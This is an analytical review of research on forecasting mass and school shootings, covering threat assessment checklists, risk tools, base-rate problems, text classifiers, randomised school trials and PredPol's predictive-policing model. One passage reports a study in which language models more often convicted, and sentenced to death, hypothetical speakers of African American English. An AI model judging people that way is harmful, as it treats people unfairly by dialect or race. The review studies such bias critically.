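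Publicity can also bias the data on leakage. In the Violence Project data, attackers who leaked their intent killed an average of 8.5 people, compared with 6.1 for those who did not. Leakers may be more dangerous, but journalists and investigators also look harder at deadlier attacks, so they are more likely to find a remark that someone overheard.

Gaps in the records have the opposite effect and lower the measured rate of leakage. The Violence Project's leakage study treated missing information as a "no", so a threat that a friend never mentioned to anyone counts as no threat. Readers can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because the published rates don't show which is larger.

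### Whose warnings reach the record

Recorded warning signs differ by race. In the 2021 leakage study, 54% of white shooters had leaked, compared with 38% of all others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for mental health. In *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, the 171 shootings with confirmed warning signs account for 53% of the white perpetrators on the full list (109 of 207) and 38% of the Black perpetrators (32 of 85). The two databases share many cases, so the second result only weakly confirms the first.

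If the gap is real, a method that relies on warnings will miss a larger share of nonwhite attackers than of white attackers. Nonwhite attackers may say less beforehand, or they may say just as much to people who don't report it or whom journalists and police never interview. The figures concern false negatives and don't measure whether harmless Black students are more likely than harmless white students to have a remark treated as a threat.

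### A retrospective test of threat assessment

Capellan and Lewandowski (2019), in *Can threat assessment help police prevent mass public shootings?*, studied 278 US mass public shootings between 1966 and 2016. They examined the threats and leaks that came before the shootings to see whether threat assessment would have identified the offenders. They concluded that it could be an effective tool for the police, but they also found that people under-report threats, and that what a threat contains and who makes it are poor guides to how much risk to assign.

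Under-reporting is severe. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi studied 175 perpetrators selected because they had shown warning signs. Someone reported the leakage in 66 of these cases, and the police heard about it in 45. Those are 17% and 12% of all 378 perpetrators on the original list. Leakage goes unreported partly because of timing and partly because people are reluctant to report it. Friends, parents and co-workers were most likely to have noticed the signs, and a parent who reports a son to the police may be wrong about him.

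If the wording of real attackers' threats is a poor guide to risk, this matters more for procedures such as CSTAG, in which a team grades a threat partly by what the student said and meant. The team could then hear about an attacker in time and still judge the threat transient.

A retrospective test on attackers also cannot count false positives. A rule of arresting everyone who ever made a threat would get the best possible score, because the 278 cases include nobody who would have been arrested wrongly.

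### The RAND project

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tried to address this limitation by studying foiled plots and mistaken investigations as well as attacks. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes a search of 27 databases and the web for US cases between 1995 and 2020. The researchers counted any attack or plot that endangered, or was meant to endanger, at least four people in a public place. They excluded gang violence, organised crime and domestic violence that did not deliberately target the wider public. They coded 640 cases on 33 variables, spending an average of 20 to 25 minutes gathering information on each case.

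The researchers defined a false-positive case as one in which the authorities arrested someone, or went beyond a preliminary investigation, on suspicion of preparing a mass attack, but the person was probably not planning one. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, says the researchers included these cases to provide a control group.

Including false-positive cases was a good idea, but RAND's account of its methods does not give the number of them, although RAND offers the full data on request. The definition would make any count too low. It leaves out tips that the police dismissed after a quick look, students whom a school suspended without a full police investigation, and everyone who accepted a plea bargain. Some harmless people plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence. Mistaken investigations would also be harder to find because the 27 databases record attacks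 and plots.

RAND's definition of a foiled plot is too broad. It included school threats that the police judged credible, and the team found so many that it stopped before collecting them all. A student who made an empty threat therefore counts as a would-be attacker if the police believed it. If officers more readily believe threats from some groups of students, those groups will appear more dangerous in the data, and a researcher who tests a warning sign against these cases will partly be testing whether it matches police judgments.

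#### Reports from the public

The project's best-known finding is that tips from the public stopped about two-thirds of the prevented attacks, according to RAND's *Key Takeaways for Preventing Attacks*, or "almost two-thirds", according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023). More than half of the 640 plots ended before anyone was hurt, according to an article by RAND's Doug Irving, excerpted by Giving Compass. One tip came from a woman who had read her grandson's plan to put bombs under the bleachers at his school.

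This is good evidence that relatives and friends can detect planned attacks, which no screening program has been shown to do. But two-thirds is a share of foiled plots, not the success rate of tips, and it would be the same whether the public had sent in a thousand reports or a million. RAND's breakdown of how plots came to light also includes accurate tips to the authorities that did not prevent an attack.

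#### Which signs RAND kept

RAND's *What Warning Signs Look Like and Where They Have Come From* recommends looking for a serious intent to attack combined with concrete preparation, such as writing plans, trying to recruit others, visiting a site to test its security, or collecting an arsenal without an innocent reason like hunting. Its list of warning signs leaves out mental health symptoms and demographic traits because they apply to many millions of Americans. When choosing the signs, the team prioritized studies that compared attackers with a control group.

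The choice suits the prediction of rare events, since few harmless people write a plan for a massacre. But such signs are also uncommon among attackers, or at least seldom come to light. Even among the 175 perpetrators in the sample chosen for its warning signs, only 18% had watched the target in person, 10% had made a hit list and 3% had tried to recruit someone. These signs would produce fewer false positives than anger or depression but would miss most attackers.

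#### What machine learning found

The RAND team also used machine learning to check whether anything in the written descriptions of the cases was associated with higher casualties. They used software that tries hundreds of algorithms and keeps the best, but found nothing they could act on. As far as the researchers could tell, the models had mainly learned that deadlier attacks have longer descriptions.

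The experiment shows how easily a model can learn from the publicity an attack received instead of the attacker's behaviour. A more powerful model trained on the same descriptions could make the same mistake, and it might look very accurate until someone used it on a person who had not yet done anything. The experiment is only weak evidence that software cannot pick out a future attacker, because it did not test that.

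### What foiled plots can show

Researchers disagree about what counts as a foiled or failed attack. Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, include only plots and incidents with no victim casualties. RAND counts an attack as unsuccessful if someone stopped it before the attacker killed or injured four bystanders. Under every definition, researchers can't be certain what the plotter would have done.

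Rocque and colleagues compared 194 averted mass public shootings with 97 completed ones from 2000 to 2019. The records do not show how many of the averted plots would have been carried out. If all of them would have been, intervention stopped two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have happened. If only one in ten would have been, it stopped about 17%, and around 175 of the people caught would never have attacked.

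Some of the plotters were dangerous. In 2018 the authorities in Michigan stopped a teenager who was planning an attack on his high school, detained him and required him to have treatment. Three years later, aged 19, he opened fire on a pier in South Haven, wounded two people and killed himself. The original case was therefore not a false positive, but the intervention did not prevent later violence. We cannot estimate from one case how many of the other plotters were like him.

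Comparing averted and completed attacks does not settle how many of the averted ones would have been carried out. Rocque and colleagues found that averted cases were more likely to involve schools and more than one plotter. These plots may simply be easier to discover, because plotters have to talk to each other and students are surrounded by people who may overhear them. In that case, the averted cases would be real attacks that were detected in time. But teenagers may also often talk about attacks they would never carry out, which would make many of the averted cases false positives.

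Foiled plots are more reliable as evidence about how information reaches the authorities. A friend or acquaintance reported nearly half of the averted cases in that study, which agrees with RAND's finding on public tips. Schools and police can use this finding without knowing how many of the plots were real, because they need people to come forward either way. Irving notes that people worried about a potential shooter are much more likely to talk to that person, or do nothing, than to report their concern.

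## Tests of checklists and text classifiers against comparison groups

In a known-groups study, researchers assemble a group of attackers and a group of people who did not attack, then check whether raters or software can tell them apart. Unlike a case series, which has no comparison group, this design lets researchers estimate specificity as well as sensitivity, but both figures depend heavily on whom they choose for comparison.

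The design also requires researchers to know each person's outcome. *Evaluating threats of mass shootings in the psychiatric setting* (2021) describes 21 court orders that Californians sought because they feared a mass shooting. The orders removed 52 firearms, and none of the people subject to the orders committed gun violence or suicide in the following year. Researchers cannot put these people in either group, because some might have attacked if they had kept their guns.

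### How the TRAP-18 works

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist for assessing people who might carry out a terrorist attack, particularly alone. The psychologist J. Reid Meloy wrote it, holds the copyright and earns income from it. Ten of its 18 items are "distal characteristics", which may be present for years. They include a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, a thwarted career, a mental disorder and a history of criminal violence. The other eight are "proximal warning behaviours", patterns that Meloy regards as signs of rising risk. Researchers have also applied these eight to school attackers.

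The assessor marks each TRAP-18 item present or absent, or leaves it unscored if there is too little information. The tool has no official total or cut-off because it is a structured professional judgement tool, meaning that the assessor makes the decision, using the list as a guide. Under the guidance, a person with only distal characteristics should be monitored, while a single warning behaviour is enough to call for active management, such as interviewing the person and the family.

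### German school shooters and other students of concern

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, tested the eight behaviours on nine young men who attacked German schools between 1999 and 2010. The researchers call all nine "shooters", although only seven used firearms. The comparison group was 31 students who had alarmed someone, usually with a threat or a worrying remark, but according to the authorities had no serious intention of attacking. The researchers found these students through news reports and then read their court files.

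| Warning behaviour | Shooters | Other students | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack | 9 of 9 | 2 of 31 | 100% | 94% |
| Fixation: growing preoccupation with a person or cause | 8 of 8 | 5 of 31 | 100% | 84% |
| Identification: seeing oneself as a warrior or admiring past attackers | 9 of 9 | 3 of 31 | 100% | 90% |
| Novel aggression: a first act of violence, unrelated to the target | 5 of 9 | 1 of 31 | 56% | 97% |
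| Energy burst: more frequent or varied activity related to the target | 2 of 9 | 0 of 31 | 22% | 100% |
| Leakage: telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 9 of 9 | 28 of 31 | 100% | 10% |
| Last resort: desperation that leaves violence as the only option | 7 of 9 | 0 of 31 | 78% | 100% |
| Direct threat: threatening the target or telling the police | 1 of 9 | 12 of 31 | 11% | 61% |

Pathway behaviour separated the groups best. Leakage hardly separated them, since most of the harmless students were in the study because they had leaked or made a threat. Leakage may still distinguish attackers from the general public, but it adds little when a school team has to sort students who have already come to its attention, often by saying something alarming.

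At least 28 of the 31 harmless students would have met the rule's threshold for active management, which is one warning behaviour, so the rule's specificity in this sample was at most 10%.

The figures for the other behaviours are high partly because of how the researchers chose the comparison group. To make the contrast with the shooters as sharp as possible, they excluded any student whom the police, a psychiatrist or another expert had judged to pose even a mild risk of violence. They also excluded cases in which an intervention might have prevented an attack. These are the cases a threat assessment team would find hardest. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A test that distinguishes the very ill from the plainly healthy may do much worse on patients whose condition is in doubt.

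The raters also knew which students had killed, and this may have made it easier to find signs of fixation in them, such as "increasingly strident opinion" and an angry undertone. Meloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their findings preliminary. They settled each rating by consensus and did not measure agreement between raters, so we do not know whether two people working separately would have given the same ratings.

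The samples are also small. All nine shooters showed pathway behaviour, which is compatible with an actual sensitivity as low as 66%. Two false positives among 31 students are compatible with an actual false positive rate between about 1% and 21%.

#### The same test at a realistic base rate

Of the 11 students in the study who showed pathway behaviour, nine were shooters, a positive predictive value of 82%. But shooters made up nine of the 40 people in the sample, a far higher proportion than any school team sees.

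*Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a rough correction. In 2019 the Berlin police recorded about one threat of severe school violence every three weeks. Berlin has about 4.4% of Germany's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean around 390 threats a year, or 5,900 over 15 years. Germany had 11 such attacks between 1999 and 2013. The correction generously assumes that all 11 attackers had come to police attention through a threat and showed pathway behaviour.

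A team that flagged pathway behaviour would then have caught all 11 attackers, but also about 380 (6.5%) of the 5,900 harmless students. The predictive value falls from 82% to 2.8%, or one correct flag in 36. It would be about 16% if the true false positive rate were 1%, and under 1% if that rate were 21%. The sample of nine shooters and 31 other students is too small to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

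One correct flag in 36 would be a very good result for such a rare event, but that ratio depends on how many threats the authorities record. Ahlig and colleagues cite four threats per school across 16,845 Texas schools in 2021–22, or about 67,000 threats. The same false positive rate would produce more than 4,300 wrong flags among them.

#### What people noticed at the time

To avoid hindsight bias, Ahlig and colleagues went through the court and police files on the 11 German attackers and counted only what other people had noticed before the attacks. Two of the researchers independently coded 1,141 behaviours and reached a kappa of 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

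In every case, someone had noticed another warning behaviour before the first leakage or direct threat, which supports the idea that teams should look beyond threats. But the first leakage came between 70 days and nearly six years before the attack, and people first noticed pathway behaviour an average of 760 days before it. A team could therefore correctly identify a student as dangerous without knowing whether an attack would come within a month or in two years.

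The coding was also very broad. It counted a death threat that the listener took as a joke, and it could count a pupil's failure to react when attacked as fixation on an injustice. One attacker's first warning behaviour was dated to age four. The study had no comparison group of children who never hurt anyone.

### Adults who had made threats

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test but has other weaknesses. It surveyed 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone between 2015 and 2020. The researchers recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After the threat, 133 had committed or attempted physical violence and 124 had not.

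The violent group reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviours, against 2.1 in the nonviolent group. Pathway behaviour appeared in 91 of the 133 violent people and 23 of the 124 others, a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 81%. (The published table gives lower percentages because it divides most of the counts by all 257 participants.) When the researchers considered all the behaviours together, the best predictors were pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression, each of which roughly tripled or quadrupled the odds of violence.

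These people differed less clearly than the German students did, and specificity was lower, as expected from spectrum bias. Acting on a single warning behaviour would again flag most of the nonviolent group, since 73% of them had made a direct threat to the target. Almond and colleagues still recommend assessing anyone who shows even one behaviour if resources permit. Their data better support their other suggestion, which is to give priority to people who show several.

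In this sample, 80% of the people who reported pathway behaviour had been violent, but so had 52% of all participants. If only one in ten people who made threats became violent, 29% of those who reported pathway behaviour would do so. The study also counted pushing and slapping as violence, which made the outcome much broader than an attack.

The participants' answers may be unreliable. Twenty-four of the 257 reported a homicide or attempted homicide, a surprisingly high number for a paid online survey. The researchers removed 88 people who gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question, but this check would not catch someone who lied consistently. Participants also described their behaviour from memory, and those who had been violent may have remembered more planning because they knew what it led to.

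The groups also differed by race. Of the 42 Black participants, 33 were in the violent group, compared with 94 of the 195 white participants. This online sample cannot establish how often either racial group turns to violence. But when recorded rates differ this much, error rates can easily differ too, and the researchers did not compare error rates by race.

### Tests of the TRAP-18 itself

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research published up to the end of 2021. It found 20 studies of six tools, covering 1,106 people, and 13 of the studies concerned the TRAP-18. No study assessed people first and then followed them to see who became violent. Nearly all the participants were men, and all were adults, so the review offers no support for using these tools on schoolchildren.

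Researchers usually agreed when they scored the TRAP-18. Two raters reached a kappa of 0.76 on 58 cases, and another pair reached 0.90 on 22. Agreement may be much lower among people who use such tools at work. Two experienced researchers reached a kappa of 0.93 when they scored 50 cases with the ERG22+, a checklist for extremist offenders. When 33 trained practitioners used it on two cases, their kappa was 0.47 on the first and 0.59 on the second. The less experienced practitioners reached 0.29 on the first. A person's ERG22+ result could therefore depend on who assesses them.

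Four studies covering a combined 238 people tested whether those who committed extremist violence had higher total TRAP-18 scores than those who did not. The pooled correlation between score and violence was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but results varied so much between studies that this average is hard to interpret.

| People studied | Number | Correlation with violence |
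|---|---|---|
| Islamist extremists | 80 | 0.64 |
| Far-right extremists | 58 | 0.65 |
| Homeless people with severe mental illness | 44 | 0.82 |
| Attackers and others of national security concern | 56 | 0.21 |

The best result came from the study of homeless people, in which the two violent participants scored higher than everyone else. A score unrelated to violence would rank those two highest about once in 946 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But two attackers are far too few to estimate sensitivity, and the outcome was already known when the researchers scored them.

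The correlation of 0.62 is well above what established tools achieve in neighbouring fields. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suspect that it reflects biased samples or overfitting, where a method matches the peculiarities of the cases it was developed on and then fails on new ones. Their suspicion is reasonable, because studies that follow people forward in time usually give lower figures than those that look back.

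Some of the comparisons also measure the wrong thing. One study compared 67 lone attackers who carried out their plans with 44 whom the authorities stopped. Pathway behaviour was more common among those who were stopped (93% against 72%), probably because visible preparations helped the police to catch them. The difference is therefore not evidence that planning makes someone less dangerous.

Another kind of error occurs when missing information makes an attacker look less dangerous. When researchers scored 77 Islamist cases from public sources, they had to leave about half of the 18 items blank. European cases had more blanks than American ones, and fewer of them received a recommendation for active monitoring, although everyone in the sample had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group.

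None of the 20 studies tested whether assessors' overall judgements, such as low, moderate or high risk, were right, although these judgements matter most in practice. Assessors are supposed to weigh the items to reach a judgement, whereas the studies add them up. The studies also gave no false positive rate for telling attackers from people who did not attack. These are serious omissions for a tool whose users may put someone under surveillance.

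### General violence risk tools and the area under the curve

Tools for predicting ordinary violence have a much stronger research base, because prisons and psychiatric hospitals can follow large numbers of people after release. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) found that about 24% of the people studied offended over an average of roughly four years. The tools designed to predict violence had a median positive predictive value of 41%, so more than half of the people they classed as dangerous had no recorded violent offence during the follow-up. Among those classed as low risk, 91% had none.

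Researchers more often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite pooled values of 0.74 for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and 0.70 for the HCR-20, which clinicians often use with psychiatric patients. A 2022 meta-analysis found a value of 0.69 for the Static-99R, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. The pooled TRAP-18 result corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.87.

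An AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen violent person higher than a randomly chosen nonviolent one, so it stays the same whether attackers make up half the population or one in 5 million. This makes it convenient for comparing tools but misleading for anyone who has to act on a flag, because it doesn't show what share of flagged people are attackers.

Suppose a new test of students has an AUC of 0.90, higher than that of any established tool above, and that the scores of attackers and harmless students follow bell curves of the same width. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless students, the test would catch about 30% of attackers. In the imaginary country with 50 million students and 10 attackers, it would flag three attackers and 500,000 harmless students. About one flag in 165,000 would be correct.

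### Programs that score writing

*Profiling School Shooters* (Neuman, Assaf and colleagues, 2015) used automated text analysis to compare texts by six school shooters with 6,056 texts by male bloggers. The program measured how similar each text was to words describing particular traits and feelings, treating words as similar if they occur in similar contexts. The shooters' texts scored higher for narcissism, humiliation and revenge.

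The researchers proposed using such scores to rank texts so that a human expert could read the most worrying ones first. This is a more modest aim than automatic identification, and it can save a lot of reading. If all six shooters ranked in the top 3%, for example, the expert would have to read about 180 texts, nearly all of them by innocent writers, which seems manageable. But about one text in 1,000 in this collection came from a shooter. In a country with 50 million students, the top 3% would be 1.5 million people.

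Spectrum bias probably inflates the accuracy measured in this comparison too. Some shooters write to explain or rehearse a massacre, while most bloggers write about their lives and interests. It would be harder to distinguish shooters from people who write about revenge and never act on it, such as bullied teenagers, horror writers and fans of violent music, but a sample of ordinary blogs contains few of them.

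Having only six attackers also makes overfitting easy. If a feature of writing has nothing to do with violence and appears in half of all texts, the chance that all six shooters' texts share it is 1 in 64. A program that checked 1,000 such features would find about 16 that all six shared by coincidence. Neuman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing traits that psychologists already associated with shooters. Their method still needs to be tested on a new set of attackers, and there are very few.

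#### The Cincinnati classifier

Because there are so few attackers to study, Barzman, Ni and colleagues at Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained a classifier to predict their own ratings of students' violence risk instead of attacks. For *Automated Risk Assessment for School Violence* (2018), they interviewed 103 students aged 12 to 18 from the hospital's psychiatric clinics, wards and emergency department. Using two 14-item scales, they judged 55 of the students to be at moderate or high risk of violence and 48 at low risk. The classifier reproduced these judgements from the interview transcripts with an AUC of 0.91.

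That figure measures how closely the software matched clinicians' judgments, and it includes no data on school attacks. It shows that software can learn which interviews worried clinicians, which could save time or make their ratings more consistent. The study did not follow the students to see whether the clinicians were right. If they overestimated the danger posed by one group of students, a classifier that copied the mistake would score as more accurate. Adding demographic and socioeconomic data raised the AUC by less than half a percentage point, so there is little reason to include such data.

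The sample was also very different from a typical school's student body. More than half the students counted as moderate or high risk, and all were already psychiatric patients.

#### Large language models

Large language models can use context that a list of words misses, so they may well rate threats more accurately than these older programs. But testing them on the writings of past attackers could be misleading, because famous manifestos, and thousands of articles about them, are likely to be in the models' training data. A model may rate such a text as dangerous because its training data linked the text to an attack, just as a human rater may be influenced by knowing that the writer went on to kill. A fair test would need texts that were never public, by writers whose later actions are known.

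It would also need to check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of them matched in meaning, and asked for judgements about the writers. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The models were older ones and the task was not threat assessment, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the method would suit a threat classifier. Researchers could write the same joke, complaint or threat in two dialects and count how often the classifier flags only one version. Because the meaning is the same, a difference in base rates could not justify the gap.

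## Randomised trials of school threat assessment and predictive patrols

A checklist that separates attackers from harmless people in a study may still do no good when a school uses it. Randomised trials can test whether it helps. Researchers randomly choose which schools, police districts or days will use a method, then compare their outcomes with those of the rest. If there are enough schools, districts or days, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the method.

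The accuracy of a forecast does not determine whether acting on it helps. Counselling may prevent fights even when a school misjudges who is dangerous. Police who knew exactly where a burglary was planned would still not prevent it if the burglar waited for the patrol car to leave.

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A trial with low power often finds no significant difference even when the method works, so a null result from such a trial is weak evidence that the method fails.

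### The Virginia trial

*BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what happens after behavioural threat assessment and management in schools, cites only one randomised trial. In that trial, published in 2012, Dewey Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan tested the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines, an earlier version of CSTAG, in a school division with 40 schools and about 32,000 students. Twenty randomly chosen schools received the training, while the other 20 waited a year and served as the control group. The control schools followed a zero tolerance approach, which typically means immediately removing from school any student who makes a threat, regardless of how serious it is.

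*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) reports what happened to the 201 students whom staff identified as having made threats of violence during the school year, 100 of them in the trained schools.

| Outcome | Trained schools | Control schools | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| Parent conference | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
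| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Alternative school placement | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |

The odds ratios adjust for the students' sex and race, the type of school and the severity of the threat. They are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Cornell and Lovegrove describe students in the trained schools as about one-third as likely to receive a long-term suspension, but 25% of them received one, compared with 49% of control students, so they were about half as likely. The one-third figure is a ratio of odds, 25 to 75 divided by 49 to 51, which gives 0.35. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* makes the same error in reverse, describing control students as "almost three times more likely" to be suspended for more than ten days when they were about twice as likely.

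The training still had a large effect, sparing about one in four students who made a threat from a long suspension. Most of these students were never going to hurt anyone, so the trial is good evidence that threat assessment can reduce the harm schools do to students who pose no danger.

Students in the same school share the administrators who decide on suspensions, so 201 students in 40 schools provide less information than 201 unrelated cases would. But even if they were equivalent to only about 110 unrelated cases, a gap of 24 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. Staff also identified the students after the training, and the training could have changed the kinds of threat they noticed or recorded. It is somewhat reassuring that the two groups of schools identified almost equal numbers of students.

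The outcomes also limit what the trial can prove. Suspension and counselling are decisions by school staff, and the training tells staff to suspend less and counsel more. The trial shows that staff did so, but not that students behaved any better afterwards or that the teams correctly distinguished transient threats from substantive ones.

#### Violence and shootings

Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, so Cornell and his colleagues did not compare the two groups on violence. A comparison would have been almost useless with so few cases. If the training had no effect, each of the seven would be about equally likely to come from either group, and a split of six to one or more extreme would occur about one time in eight. Only a split of seven to none would have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

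Shootings are far rarer. Cornell calculates from the 2024 figures that the average American school would have a fatal shooting once every 5,909 years. A group of 40 schools would have one about every 148 years.

If threat assessment halved the number of fatal school shootings, a trial would need to run until about 68 such shootings had happened to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even a trial that randomised every school in the United States would take about four years to reach that number. Half the schools would also have to give up their threat assessment teams, which most schools now have.

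#### Black and white students

Cornell and Lovegrove reanalysed the data to see whether the training had helped Black and white students equally. They found no significant difference between the races for any of the four outcomes and concluded that both groups had benefited similarly.

The test was too small to support that conclusion, with 146 Black students and only 48 white ones. If about half of the white students were in trained schools, the data could not rule out a fourfold difference between the two races' odds ratios for suspension. Even an equal benefit would leave some inequality, because Black students made up 58% of the division's enrolment but 73% of the students whom staff identified as making threats, which put them disproportionately at risk of suspension.

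### School comparisons without random assignment

Other studies have compared schools that chose to use the guidelines with schools that did not. These studies are called quasi-experiments because the schools were not assigned at random. Cornell and Lovegrove compared 971 Virginia schools that had adopted the guidelines with 824 that had not. The adopters had 19% fewer long-term suspensions and 8% fewer short-term ones. Principals who dislike suspending students might be more likely to adopt the guidelines, so some of the gap may have existed before adoption.

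An earlier study by Cornell's group followed 23 high schools from the year before they adopted the guidelines to the year after. Long-term suspensions fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 students, while the rate at 26 control schools stayed at 10.9. Bullying infractions fell from 5.3 to 1.1 per 1,000, the 79% reduction that Daviess quotes. But the adopting schools started with more than four times the control schools' rate of bullying infractions, and an unusually high rate tends to fall the next year whatever a school does.

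These comparisons do not show whether CSTAG is better than other kinds of threat assessment. *Student threat assessment as an alternative to exclusionary discipline* (Maeng, Cornell and Huang, 2020) compared 657 students in 260 CSTAG schools with 661 students in 267 schools that used a more general approach. The odds of suspension were 41% lower in the CSTAG schools and the odds of law enforcement action were 53% lower, but again the schools had not been assigned at random. However, Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

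In Germany, researchers evaluated a threat assessment programme called NETWASS in 98 schools with 3,473 staff. *Protecting Educators* (Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the training. In 32 schools, psychologists from the research team trained a crisis prevention team for two days and other staff for two hours. In 37 schools, school psychologists or police officers trained the team, and the principal or a team member then trained the staff. In the other 29, everyone received a two-hour presentation of an information booklet.

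Staff knew more about school shootings and were better at evaluating warning signs after each of the three versions. About half the gain in evaluation skills was lost by the follow-up in the schools that had the most training and in those that had only the booklet. Members of the crisis teams also felt safer, but other staff did not.

Every school in the NETWASS study received some training, so the study cannot separate the programme's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice. It also measured what staff knew and felt, and teachers who score higher on a test about warning signs may catch more dangerous students, report more harmless ones, or both.

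### How the PredPol algorithm works

Police trials can measure crime itself, because burglary and car theft are common. The best-known trials tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a company that sold police forces predictions of where crime would occur. The algorithm is a self-exciting point process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The model suits burglary because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded.

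Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, explain the version that police used. The software divides the area into boxes 150 metres square and collects the times and places of crimes reported over the past 365 days. For each box, it calculates the expected number of crimes per day at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate, μ, is high in boxes that have had a lot of crime over the year. The sum adds a contribution from each earlier crime in the same box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. Each crime triggers an average of θ further crimes. The effect fades at rate ω, so the average delay before a triggered crime is 1/ω days.

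Suppose each crime triggers 0.2 more crimes on average, with an average delay of ten days, so θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A crime then initially adds 0.02 to the daily rate in its box, and this addition shrinks by about 10% a day.

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate per day | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Earlier crimes | 1 and 5 days ago | 30 days ago |
| Added by earlier crimes | 0.030 | 0.001 |
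| Expected crimes per day, today | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Expected crimes per day, after a quiet week | 0.035 | 0.040 |

Box A ranks higher today because of its two recent crimes, although Box B has more crime over the year. If neither box has another crime, Box B overtakes Box A within a week.

Nobody records which crimes triggered which, so the software estimates μ, θ and ω. It starts with guesses and works out how likely each crime is to have been triggered by an earlier one. When the second crime in Box A happened, the first was four days old and contributed 0.013 of the total rate of 0.033, so there was a 40% chance that it had triggered the second. The software then uses these probabilities to improve its guesses. For example, the new θ is the expected number of triggered crimes divided by the total number of crimes. It repeats the two steps until the values settle, then ranks the boxes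 and puts the top 20 on a map for each police shift.

The method cannot forecast a mass shooting at a school that has never had one, because there are no earlier shootings to count.

### Accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues measured the algorithm's accuracy when officers were not acting on its forecasts, because patrols might prevent the crimes it predicted. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift for 58 days, and nobody sent patrols to either set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers checked each method's forecasts on the 117 days when officers used the other method's map.

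| Division | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Share of area in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.32% |

The algorithm beat the analysts in all three divisions. Its sensitivity, the percentage of crimes that fell in the boxes it flagged, was impressive for such small areas, but its positive predictive value was very low. In Southwest it flagged 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or 4,680 in all, and only 46 crimes happened in them. At least 99% of the flags were false positives, meaning that no crime of the predicted kind took place in the flagged box during that shift.

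The analysts were not a very strong benchmark, since all three did about as well as a map that simply counted the crimes in each box over the previous seven days. In Southwest, an average of 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from identifying places that have crime all year round, which police could also do by counting the past year's crimes. Mohler and colleagues cite other studies in which statistical models outperformed maps based on simple counts, but the maps they tested alongside the analysts covered only three or seven days.

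### Whether the Los Angeles patrols reduced crime

The field trial covered 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. They were told to spend any available time in the boxes marked on the map and to use their own judgement about what to do there.

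The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues calculated this figure by relating daily crime counts to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, an extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58.

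The trial randomised which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had spare time, and they have more of it on days with fewer crimes. Crime would therefore tend to be lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols had no effect.

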